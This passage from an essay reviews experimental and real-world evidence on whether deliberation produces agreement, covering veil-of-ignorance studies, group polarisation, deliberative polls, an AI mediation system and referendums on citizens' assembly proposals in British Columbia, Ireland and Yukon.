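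The groups also agreed less than the headline figure suggests. Among those that chose a guaranteed minimum, the average minimum was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities, but $19,700 in Warsaw. Groups from Manitoba and Warsaw could endorse the same principle but differ by more than $9,000 on what a poor household should get.

Some groups then earned money by correcting spelling mistakes and paid taxes under their principle, ranking the principles again after each round. This tested whether they still supported the principle once they knew who was paying for it, but only within a single session.

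### Reasoning behind the veil alone

Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the veil on individuals, with no group discussion. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, some people considered a dilemma from behind the veil and then judged the ordinary version, while others judged only the ordinary version.

In the footbridge case, a participant imagined that she was equally likely to be any of the six people involved. She would have a five in six chance of surviving if somebody pushed the man off the bridge, and a one in six chance if nobody did. The experimenters asked what she would want purely out of self-interest, and then whether pushing him would be morally acceptable. People who did this exercise were more likely to approve of the push. The exercise also made people more likely to favour the greater total benefit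 in a medical dilemma, a choice between two charities and a question about driverless cars.

The exercise asks people to work with probabilities and imagine other people's positions, and either could have changed their answers even if impartiality had no effect. To test this, the researchers told one group that they had a nine in ten chance of being the only passenger in a driverless car and a one in ten chance of being one of nine pedestrians. They told the veil group the reverse, so that participants were equally likely to be any of the ten people. Both groups did similar calculations, but the veil group was more willing to let the car sacrifice its passenger.

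A weakness of this comparison is that participants in both groups may simply have carried their first answer over to the second question. In the veil group, the selfish answer to the first question was to save the pedestrians, while in the other group it was to save the passenger. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found this kind of carry-over when they changed the order of trolley cases. Huang and colleagues report that anchoring, the pull of an earlier answer on a later one, cannot explain their results.

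*Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* (Greene, Huang and Bazerman) argues that the findings support consequentialist ethics. That follows only if the veil of ignorance is the right test of a moral judgement. Someone who objects to using the man as a means of stopping the trolley can agree that she would choose the better odds behind the veil, and still deny that this makes it permissible to push him.

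The experiments provide better evidence of convergence where people disagree because their interests differ. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (2021), Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked Americans during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic who should get a hospital's last ventilator. A patient of 65 had arrived just before a patient of 25, and whoever got the ventilator would live to 80. Behind the veil of ignorance, a participant had an even chance of being either patient. Saving the older patient would therefore give her an average of 7.5 more years of life, while saving the younger would give her 27.5.

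In two online studies, with 414 and 1,276 participants, the veil-of-ignorance exercise made people more willing to save the younger patient. The effect was largest among older participants, who went from opposing priority for the young to supporting it. This is interpersonal convergence between people with different starting points, and it happened because the exercise removed a likely cause of their disagreement. The exercise would probably produce less agreement among people who disagree about the ventilator on principle, for example because one of them thinks every patient has an equal claim regardless of age. Participants gave their moral judgements straight after the exercise, so their new opinions might not have lasted.

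### Helping the worst-off, or collecting more trees

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, got closer to the answer Rawls expected. They recruited 2,508 people in the United Kingdom for five online studies. Each participant collected trees alongside three computer programs, which the researchers presented as other people in every study except the fourth. The four players had fields with different numbers of trees, and an AI assistant could help them. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the players with the poorest fields or maximise the total number of trees collected by helping those with the richest. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

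In four of the five studies, people who didn't know their field were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, not knowing multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6, which would raise a share of 50 per cent to about 72 per cent. In the fifth study, Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the two rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", leaving only charts of the results. The difference was then no longer statistically significant. That study was small, with 235 participants, but it suggests that the words "most disadvantaged" contributed to the difference.

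Weidinger and colleagues then gave everyone a new field at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. They focused on people who now stood to lose from their original choice. In the second study, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off stuck to that choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had made it knowing their field. Among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, only 29 per cent stuck to it if they had chosen behind the veil, and 33 per cent if they had not.

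Weidinger and colleagues connect this steadfastness with reflective equilibrium, but a person can also stick to a rule out of stubbornness. The participants had not tested their rule on other cases or revised anything to make it fit. The session took about 11 minutes, and the second choice was hypothetical.

Political outlook barely predicted what people chose behind the veil, which suggests that the veil might help people with opposed politics to agree. People's explanations of their choices were much more closely related to what they chose. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices, while their attitude to risk accounted for less than 7 per cent. But people wrote these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they made for another reason.

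People behind the veil favoured a guaranteed minimum in one set of experiments, the greater total benefit in another and the worst-off in a third. These results are less contradictory than they look, because the participants had different options. Weidinger and colleagues offered only two rules, which did not include the compromise that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students liked, but they suggest testing such compromises in future. The veil can stop people from favouring themselves, but the experimenters still choose the options. The online projects included no discussion, and the researchers did not ask an outside public to judge the results.

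### Boulder and Colorado Springs

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports a 2005 experiment on what happens when people who already agree talk to each other. The researchers recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. To make sure the recruits were typical of their city's politics, they asked what people thought of Dick Cheney, then the Republican vice-president. They sent home anyone in Boulder who liked him and anyone in Colorado Springs who did not.

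The participants met in small groups with others from their own city. They discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty to limit global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action (giving some preference to members of disadvantaged groups), and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. Each person recorded their opinion anonymously before the discussion and again after the group had tried to reach a decision.

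On all three issues, the people from Boulder became more liberal and the people from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarisation. After talking, members of a like-minded group tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they started with. In their 2006 working paper, Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie report that discussion also increased agreement within the groups and widened the division between the two cities.

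Agreement can increase within every group while people as a whole move further apart. In an invented example, three people in each city rate their support for the climate treaty from 0 to 10. In Boulder they answer 5, 7 and 9, and in Colorado Springs 1, 3 and 5. After talking, everyone in Boulder answers 8 and everyone in Colorado Springs answers 2, so the two people who both started at 5 are now six points apart. Someone who looked at only one city would see complete agreement, but the gap between the two averages has grown from 4 points to 6, and the variance of all six answers has risen from 6.7 to 9.

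Social psychologists explain group polarisation in several ways. If most people in a room lean one way, most of the arguments they can think of will too, so they hear new reasons for what they already believed. People may also become more confident when others agree with them, or adjust what they say so that the others will think well of them. Only the last of these is plainly a failure of reasoning. Someone who changes her mind because she has heard four good arguments for a treaty and one against it is responding to reasons, but the group's membership determined which reasons she heard. A philosopher who reflects alone, or with colleagues who share her views, has the same difficulty.

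Sunstein (2009) adds that polarisation can reinforce itself if a group separates from everyone else. Its members learn to dismiss what outsiders think, so nothing interrupts their drift towards the extreme. He believes that extremist movements often grow this way, and that polarisation also affects ordinary decisions, such as what people eat and where they live.

The Colorado study is the most direct experimental evidence that agreement within a group can follow from where its members started. Groups in Boulder and Colorado Springs discussed the same three questions and moved in opposite directions, so their agreement cannot show that the merits of the arguments moved both. Discussion also took each city's groups further from what people in the other city believed, which gives some idea of how an outside public would have reacted to their conclusions. Nobody explained Boulder's reasons to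 the people of Colorado Springs, so we don't know whether hearing them would have made Boulder's conclusions more acceptable to them.

The study was small, and the researchers measured opinions just before and just after the discussion, so the changes may have faded. It also had no mixed groups for comparison. Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä included both kinds of group in a Finnish experiment on immigration, published in 2015. They randomly assigned people to mixed or like-minded groups, and gave every group background information, a trained moderator and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who began with negative views of immigration became more favourable to it even when they talked only to each other. Talking to like-minded people still risks group polarisation, but a well-run discussion can avoid it, so the way a discussion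 is run may matter as much as who takes part.

### Mixed groups with briefings and moderators

Deliberative polls include the safeguards that the Colorado groups lacked. Revel and Pénigaud's *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (2025) explains that James Fishkin designed the method because ordinary polls record the opinions of people who may know little about an issue and may never have heard the other side. The organisers try to recruit a sample that matches the population in background and opinions. They survey participants before and after the discussions, provide balanced briefings and moderators, and let participants question experts who disagree with each other. Participants don't have to reach a group decision, which reduces the pressure to give in to a majority.

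In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues held a deliberative poll called America in One Room. They brought more than 500 registered voters from across the United States to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend. The voters discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. A control group did not attend but answered the same survey questions at about the same times.

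Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn published the results in 2021. Democrats and Republicans ended the weekend closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and the shifts were large compared with those in the control group. Republicans became much less likely to want undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there legally. Democrats became much less enthusiastic about some expensive proposals, such as giving every newborn a government bond. Members of each party also came to feel more warmly towards the other.

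The participants began with opposed views and moved towards each other, so their convergence cannot be explained by shared starting points, as agreement in like-minded groups can. The control group makes it unlikely that events in the news caused the change. But it is hard to say which part of the weekend mattered, because participants read the briefings, questioned the experts, and ate meals with people they would normally have avoided. Some of the movement may have come from liking each other more, which isn't a reason to change one's mind about health care. And even when party averages move closer, the members of each party may still disagree a good deal among themselves.

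Fishkin and his colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later. The people who had attended still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they said they had voted. The researchers attribute this to a lasting increase in political engagement. The difference shows that the weekend's effects lasted, but people can remain more engaged in politics after their opinions on particular policies have drifted back.

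The researchers used the control group, a sample of the public who did not deliberate, to measure how much opinion changed without deliberation. They did not show its members the deliberators' conclusions and reasons and ask whether they accepted them. Revel and Pénigaud point out that a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had better information and more time to talk. A government cannot learn from it what the actual public thinks or will put up with. The organisers also decide which policies participants discuss, so participants may never consider the one they would have liked best.

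### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Deliberation can be useful even when people don't come to agree on the answer. Suppose that a town has to decide whether to build a small, medium or large library, and that its voters fall into three equal groups:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | small | medium | large |
| Group B | medium | large | small |
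| Group C | large | small | medium |

A majority (A and C) prefers a small library to a medium one. Another majority (A and B) prefers medium to large, and a third (B and C) prefers large to small. Whatever the council builds, two-thirds of voters would have preferred something else. If it holds two votes, the result depends on their order, so the group shows the same path dependence as a single mind. Starting with small against medium leads to a large library, but starting with medium against large leads to a small one.

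Groups A and B both see the question as how much to spend, and each likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Group C causes the trouble because it wants a large library but thinks a medium one would be a waste of money. Suppose discussion convinces group C that a medium library would be better than a small one, so that its ranking becomes large, medium, small. The medium library then beats each of the others by two to one, whichever vote the council holds first. The groups still have different first choices, but they now agree that the question is how much to spend.

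Preferences with this pattern are called single-peaked, because each person has one best point along a shared line and likes options less the further they are from it. Christian List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested in 2013 whether deliberation produces such preferences, using data from several deliberative polls. They measured the largest share of participants whose preferences were all single-peaked along the same line, before and after deliberation. In the library example, this share rises from two-thirds to all.

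In these experiments, deliberation generally brought groups closer to single-peaked preferences. The shift was larger on issues that people had not already thought much about, and among participants who seemed to have gained more from the deliberation. Agreement on the best option did not generally increase. This fits a common view among defenders of deliberation, that discussion can help people agree on what their disagreement is about without resolving it.

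The result is a problem for anyone who expects reflection to make people share the same values, but it is more encouraging for anyone who wants rules that the public can live with. If one option would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote, the losers at least know that the chairman did not decide the outcome by choosing the order of votes. But the researchers compared only opinions before and after deliberation, so they did not find out whether the losers, or anyone outside the polls, would accept the winner.

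### Letting an AI system draft the group's view

A deliberative poll is expensive, and its participants choose among options that someone else wrote. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to collect people's opinions in their own words and have used software to look for agreement. On the website Polis, for example, participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software searches for statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. The result is something like Rawls's overlapping consensus, at least on single statements, but people may vote without having reflected much.

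In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested an AI system that writes such statements itself. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that political decisions should rest on free and fair discussion. More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part. Working in small groups, they each wrote down an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The procedure then had four steps:

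1. A language model drafted several statements meant to express what the group had in common.
2. The system predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and used those predictions to select one.
3. The members criticised the selected statement in writing.
4. The system used their criticisms to write new drafts and select again, and the members judged the result.

For comparison, the researchers had a human participant write statements for the group from the same opinions. People preferred the AI system's statements in a modest majority of cases, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after the process than before. The successful statements gave some space to the minority's objections rather than simply repeating the majority's opinion. Tessler and colleagues obtained similar results with a sample chosen to resemble the UK population.

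The human mediators were not professionals, so we can learn little from the comparison about how the system would do against professionals. The system ran on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, and later models would probably write better statements. The main difficulty would still be telling whether people have come to agree or have only found a sentence they can all sign. For example, people who disagree about the voting age could all accept that young people deserve a say in decisions that affect them. Neuman's worry that language models produce polished compromises applies here.

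The members of a group never spoke to each other. They read a summary of the group's views, and some then moved towards it. A good summary may have shown them reasons they hadn't considered, but people also move towards a view when they learn that it is popular. A control group could help to separate these effects by reading a statement that gives the group's conclusion without its reasons. Researchers could also ask participants for their opinions again some months later, and ask people outside the group whether they accept the statement.

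Revel and Pénigaud criticise this kind of system. They argue that a group has no single will for software to discover, and that the result always depends partly on the design of the procedure. In systems like Tessler's, the language model both writes the statements and predicts who will like them, so its errors can affect the outcome twice. Revel and Pénigaud also think that few existing tools, from polls to language models, prompt people to reflect much on their own position.

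They think such systems could help people find common ground and understand where they really disagree. They warn against treating the output as a binding decision or using it to justify decisions politicians have already made. They compare a good summary to a compass, which helps travellers choose a direction but does not fix their route. Other researchers have gone further and proposed simulating entire citizens' assemblies with language models, then training AI systems to follow the results. No citizen would deliberate in such a simulation, and its designers would still have to ask real people whether they accepted the outcome.

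## Citizens' assemblies whose proposals went to a public vote

In a few places, governments have held referendums on proposals from mini-publics. A mini-public is a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot to resemble the population, who study and discuss an issue before making recommendations. A large mini-public that meets over several months is usually called a citizens' assembly. In a referendum on its proposal, people who took no part in the discussion accept or reject it.

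Referendums on citizens' assemblies' proposals have come closer than any experiment to showing whether outsiders accept what a group concluded after long reflection. The assembly members study the issue for months, and the voters have to live with the result. But a referendum measures opinion only on polling day, and voters may be judging the government that called it as well as the proposal.

### The record in British Columbia, Ontario and Ireland

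The table gives the main cases. The British Columbia results come from Elections BC's *Statement of Votes* (2010) and the assembly's own report, *Making Every Vote Count* (2004). The 2015 result comes from the IFES election database, and the 2024 results come from the broadcaster RTÉ (2024) and the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality (2023).

| Proposal | Support in the assembly | Support in the referendum | Threshold |
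|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, new voting system, 2005 | 146 to 7 (95%) | 57.7% | 60%, and a majority in 48 of 79 districts (won 77) |
| British Columbia, same proposal, 2009 | as above | 39.1% | 60%, and a majority in 51 of 85 districts (won 8) |
| Ontario, new voting system, 2007 | 94 to 8 (92%) | 36.9% | 60%, and a majority in 64 of 107 districts (won 5) |
| Ireland, same-sex marriage, 2015 | 79% | 62.1% | simple majority |
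| Ireland, abortion, 2018 | 87% against keeping the constitutional ban as it was; 64% for abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66.4% for replacing the ban | simple majority |
| Ireland, family, 2024 | 98.9% | 32.3% | simple majority |
| Ireland, care, 2024 | 94.4% for changing the existing clause | 26.1% | simple majority |

British Columbia's proposal would have passed in 2005 under Ireland's simple-majority threshold, so it is misleading to say the public rejected it that year.

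The table leaves out two proposals from the Irish body that recommended same-sex marriage, a convention in which a third of the members were politicians. The convention split 50 per cent to 47 on whether to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, and 73 per cent of voters rejected the change on the day they approved same-sex marriage. 61 per cent of its members also voted to change the constitution's clause on blasphemy, and in 2018, 65 per cent of voters agreed to remove the offence.

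### Near-unanimity in British Columbia

British Columbia's government set up its assembly in 2003 to decide whether the province should change how it elects its legislature. Staff wrote to 23,034 people drawn at random from the voters' list, and 1,715 (7 per cent) replied that they were interested. After selection meetings, the organisers drew one man and one woman by lot from each of the 79 districts, and later added two Indigenous members. The lottery made the assembly diverse, but all its members were willing to spend much of a year on voting systems.

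The members spent six weekends learning about the subject, then held 50 public hearings and received 1,603 written submissions. The existing system, first-past-the-post, gives each district's seat to the candidate with the most votes. Under it, the party with the most votes across the province lost the 1996 election, and in 2001 the opposition won 42 per cent of the vote but only two of the 79 seats. The members decided that a voting system should give parties seats in proportion to their votes, provide effective local representation and offer voters more choice.

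They compared two alternatives. Under a mixed-member proportional system, voters elect some members in local districts, and extra members are added from party lists to bring each party's share of seats close to its share of votes. Under the single transferable vote (STV), each district elects several members and voters rank the candidates. For example, in a district with three seats and 1,000 votes, a candidate needs 251 to win, because no more than three candidates can reach that number. A winner's surplus votes and the votes for eliminated candidates pass to those voters' next choices.

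In October 2004 the assembly preferred STV to the mixed system by 123 votes to 31. The next day it voted 142 to 11 against keeping first-past-the-post, and 146 to 7 to recommend its version of STV, called BC-STV. Since only seven members opposed the recommendation, most of the 31 who had preferred the mixed system must have supported it, as must at least four of the 11 who had voted to keep first-past-the-post. The final vote therefore overstates how far the members agreed on the best system, though it does show that many were willing to back a proposal that was not their first choice.

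The electorate was far more divided. A random sample of 153 people from a population in which 58 per cent favour a proposal would almost never split 146 to 7, so either the assembly's work changed its members' minds, or the people who volunteered were unusually open to reform, or both. The assembly also reports that the submissions it received overwhelmingly favoured a new system, so its members heard mostly from reformers.

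The government said voters in 2005 had lacked important information about what the new electoral districts would look like. It promised to have the districts drawn up and to hold a second vote. In 2009 voters could see the proposed districts, and each side received $500,000 of public money to make its case, but support fell by almost 19 points.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters only needed more information, but the two votes differed in other ways. The 2005 ballot question was whether to change to the assembly's recommended system, while the 2009 question was a choice between that system and the existing one. The second campaign also had an organised and funded opposition, and the lopsided elections of 1996 and 2001 were further in the past. The maps may even have reduced support for the proposal by showing people how large their new districts would be. The assembly's conclusion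 and reasons were the same both times, so one referendum is a rather unreliable measure of whether the public accepts a conclusion.

British Columbia held a third referendum on electoral reform in 2018, according to its Legislative Assembly. No citizens' assembly had drafted the proposal, and about 39 per cent voted for proportional representation, almost the same share as had voted for the citizens' assembly's proposal in 2009. The options were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that endorsement by the citizens' assembly was still winning many votes by 2009.

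### Different wording in Ireland

Ireland's constitution of 1937 protects the family founded on marriage. Article 41.2 adds that a woman supports the common good by her life within the home, and that the state should try to ensure that mothers don't have to take jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". In 2020 and 2021, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens considered these clauses as part of a review of gender equality.

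The members first saw a draft saying that the state's policies should reflect the value of care. In an online poll, 71 per cent asked for something stronger and more binding. The final ballot offered two replacements for Article 41.2, one that only recognised the value of care and another that obliged the state to support it. The second won by 80.9 per cent to 19.1. In December 2022 a committee of the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, published its *Final Report on Unfinished Democracy*, with draft amendments to carry out the assembly's constitutional proposals.

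The government wrote its own text instead:

| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What voters were offered |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect private and family life, including families not based on marriage | Recognise families founded on marriage or "on other durable relationships" |
| Care | Oblige the state to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community | Recognise the care that family members give each other, which the state would "strive" to support |

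The difference is larger for care. The Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL backs FLAC stance on referendums* reports that, before the vote, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the government for covering only care within families and feared unintended harm to people who receive care. An assembly member who wanted the state to have a real duty to carers could have voted no without inconsistency.

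Some voters apparently reasoned this way. *Reflecting on the Rejected Referendums in Ireland*, an article in the left-wing magazine International Viewpoint, cites an exit poll in which most supporters of the left-wing parties People Before Profit and the Social Democrats voted for the family amendment but against the care amendment. The result on care is therefore very little evidence of whether the public would have accepted the assembly's own proposal.

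The family vote is a better test, because the government's text did extend recognition beyond marriage, as 98.9 per cent of the assembly had wanted. Ireland's electoral commission, Coimisiún Toghcháin, surveyed voters for its *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024). Of those who voted no on the family amendment, 38 per cent said their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined, and 32 per cent said the wording was confusing or unclear.

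The 38 per cent who complained about the definition amount to about 26 per cent of everyone who voted. If all of them had supported a clearer text, it would have won with about 58 per cent. Poor wording could therefore explain the defeat, but only if roughly seven in ten of them would otherwise have voted yes. Some may have cited the definition as a respectable reason for a vote they had already decided on. The assembly's phrase, "forms of family life beyond the marital family", was not much more precise than the text put to voters.

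Voters also had little time. The government approved the proposals in December 2023 and held the vote on 8 March 2024, and the last information booklets arrived three days before polling. An Coimisiún Toghcháin says voters were uncertain because the government had not proposed a legal definition of durable relationships or explained how the amendment might affect tax, inheritance and immigration law. The 2015 and 2018 referendums had been easier to understand. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values* (2024) points out that the constitution clearly prevented specific reforms in those cases, whereas the 2024 amendments were more abstract.

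The 98.9 per cent figure also needs some caution. The Citizens' Assembly explains that its final votes tended to produce large majorities because members had already agreed which questions should be on the ballot. In surveys after two of the early online meetings, about 30 per cent of respondents said some members dominated the discussion, though that share fell after the organisers gave facilitators new guidance. Very few respondents thought the facilitators had pushed their own ideas.

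### Whether knowing about an assembly changes votes

Most voters cannot spend a year studying a question, but they might reasonably trust people like themselves who have. Cutler, Johnston and colleagues (2009), in *Deliberation, information, and trust*, apply this idea to British Columbia's citizens' assembly. Voters who delegate a hard choice to politicians risk the politicians pursuing their own aims, while members of an assembly chosen by lot have no seats to defend. In 2005 surveys, people who knew about the assembly were more likely to vote for its proposal.

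We can't easily tell how much of this the assembly caused. People who follow politics are more likely to have heard of an assembly, and they may also have been more dissatisfied with the existing system. Voters can also know of an assembly without knowing its reasons. If someone votes yes because she trusts the members, her vote is evidence of their reputation, but we learn little from it about whether their arguments would persuade her. The ballots in British Columbia named the assembly in both years, so even voters who had never heard of it could have taken its name as a recommendation.

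In Oregon, researchers have separated the effect of a panel's reasons from that of its reputation a little better. Since 2010, panels of about two dozen voters have studied measures already on the ballot, and the state has printed their findings in its voters' pamphlet. In the first year, one panel opposed longer mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3, but voters approved them. Another panel narrowly supported licensed shops for medical marijuana, but voters rejected them. John Gastil and colleagues later reported an experiment in which reading the panel's statement on sentencing changed how people intended to vote, though its influence was not enough to change the result of the public vote.

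*Improving access to information and restoring the public's faith in democracy* (Knobloch, 2019) reports that knowing about Oregon's panels, or using the information they provide, can increase people's faith in self-government, which is different from agreeing with a panel. Mar and Gastil (2021) describe the evidence about effects on the wider public as inconsistent, and argue that mini-publics cannot do much good on a large scale unless the public already regards them as appropriate and effective.

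A recent vote in Yukon, a territory in northern Canada, may provide better evidence. A 38-member assembly recommended in 2024 that voters rank candidates, and the government held a plebiscite on the proposal alongside the territorial election of November 2025. About 56 per cent voted in favour. Researchers led by Yukon University planned to ask the public whether they knew of the assembly's work and whether it influenced their vote. A survey conducted after the vote will still have difficulty separating the effect of knowing about the assembly from the effect of interest in politics.

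### Accepting a result one dislikes

The evidence on whether people could accept a law they voted against comes mainly from experiments on how people react to decisions, because referendums don't measure this. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found in 2019, across a large number of experiments, that fair procedures make people somewhat more willing to accept a decision, but that liking the outcome matters far more. An assembly can therefore expect only limited goodwill from people who dislike its conclusion.

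In a 2023 experiment with about 3,100 people in Belgium, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere compared government decisions made with and without a mini-public. Political support was higher with a mini-public than without one if the government adopted its recommendations, but lower if the government did not.

In Yukon, the citizens' assembly and a majority of voters both supported ranked voting. The plebiscite was not binding, however, and the incoming premier, Currie Dixon, whose party won the election held the same day, had opposed the change. Bürgerrat's *Yukon voters follow citizens' assembly* (2025) reports that Dixon said afterwards he still thought ranked voting was wrong and the exercise a waste of money. *Electoral reform not priority, despite vote* (2025), a Canadian Press report in the Lethbridge Herald, says he stopped short of promising reform.

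### Why the cases are hard to compare

The cases are too few for any statistical conclusion, and some are not independent of each other. British Columbia voted twice on one proposal, and Ireland's two votes in 2024 took place on the same day after the same unpopular campaign.

Governments also decide which proposals reach a vote. The Irish assembly on gender equality made 45 recommendations. 96.6 per cent of members supported one of them, an explicit guarantee of gender equality in the constitution, but it was not on the ballot in 2024. A government that expects to lose can choose not to hold a referendum, which makes assemblies appear to agree with the public more than they do. British Columbia and Ontario avoided this problem by promising in advance to hold a referendum if their assemblies recommended a change. Their referendums are fairer tests in this respect, and neither proposal passed.

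Voters may also pass an assembly's proposal without being much influenced by the assembly. In RTÉ's exit poll after the 2018 abortion referendum, about three-quarters of voters said they had always known how they would vote. The assembly probably helped persuade politicians to hold the referendum, but most of those voters cannot have been following its advice. Their agreement with the assembly may reflect attitudes that both groups already held.

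Voting systems also differ from abortion as a subject. Two people can agree that elections should be fair and that districts should have a local voice, and disagree only about whether STV would achieve this. The gap between assembly and public was very large on voting systems and small on abortion, where 64 per cent of the assembly and 66 per cent of voters supported broadly similar changes. One possible reason is that few members of the Canadian assemblies began with firm views about voting systems, so months of study could move them far from an electorate that had not studied the subject, whereas Irish voters had argued about abortion for decades. But one abortion referendum cannot establish a pattern, and the assembly and the voters answered different questions.

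### What a no vote might mean

Voters may reject an assembly's proposal because they lack information, distrust its backers, or have different values. The result alone doesn't show which reason applies, but each has different implications for convergence. Voters who had not heard the arguments might still agree with the assembly after reflection. Voters who distrusted the proposal's backers may have voted with little regard to its content. A rejection is good evidence that other people would not share the assembly's conclusion after reflection only if the voters were informed and trusted the backers.

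An experiment before the referendum could help to tell these explanations apart. Suppose researchers divide voters at random into three groups. The first reads only the proposal, the second also learns that an assembly chosen by lot wrote it, and the third reads the proposal with the arguments on both sides but no mention of the assembly. These invented figures show the support that each explanation would predict in its simplest form:

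| What voters read | Lack of information | Distrust of politicians | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal only | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Proposal and its authors | 40% | 55% | 40% |
| Proposal and arguments | 55% | 40% | 40% |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because all three causes may operate at once and some voters may distrust the assembly itself. Poor arguments would also produce the pattern in the third column. Researchers would therefore need to ask people what they value, what they know about the proposal and whom they trust, and ask the same people again after the campaign.

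In Ireland, researchers should also have shown some voters the assembly's wording and others the government's. The country now has a regular survey programme, the National Election and Democracy Study, which An Coimisiún Toghcháin (2025) used to study how and why people voted in 2024. The polling-day survey covered only people who voted, and turnout was 44 per cent, so it could not show what most of the electorate thought of either text.
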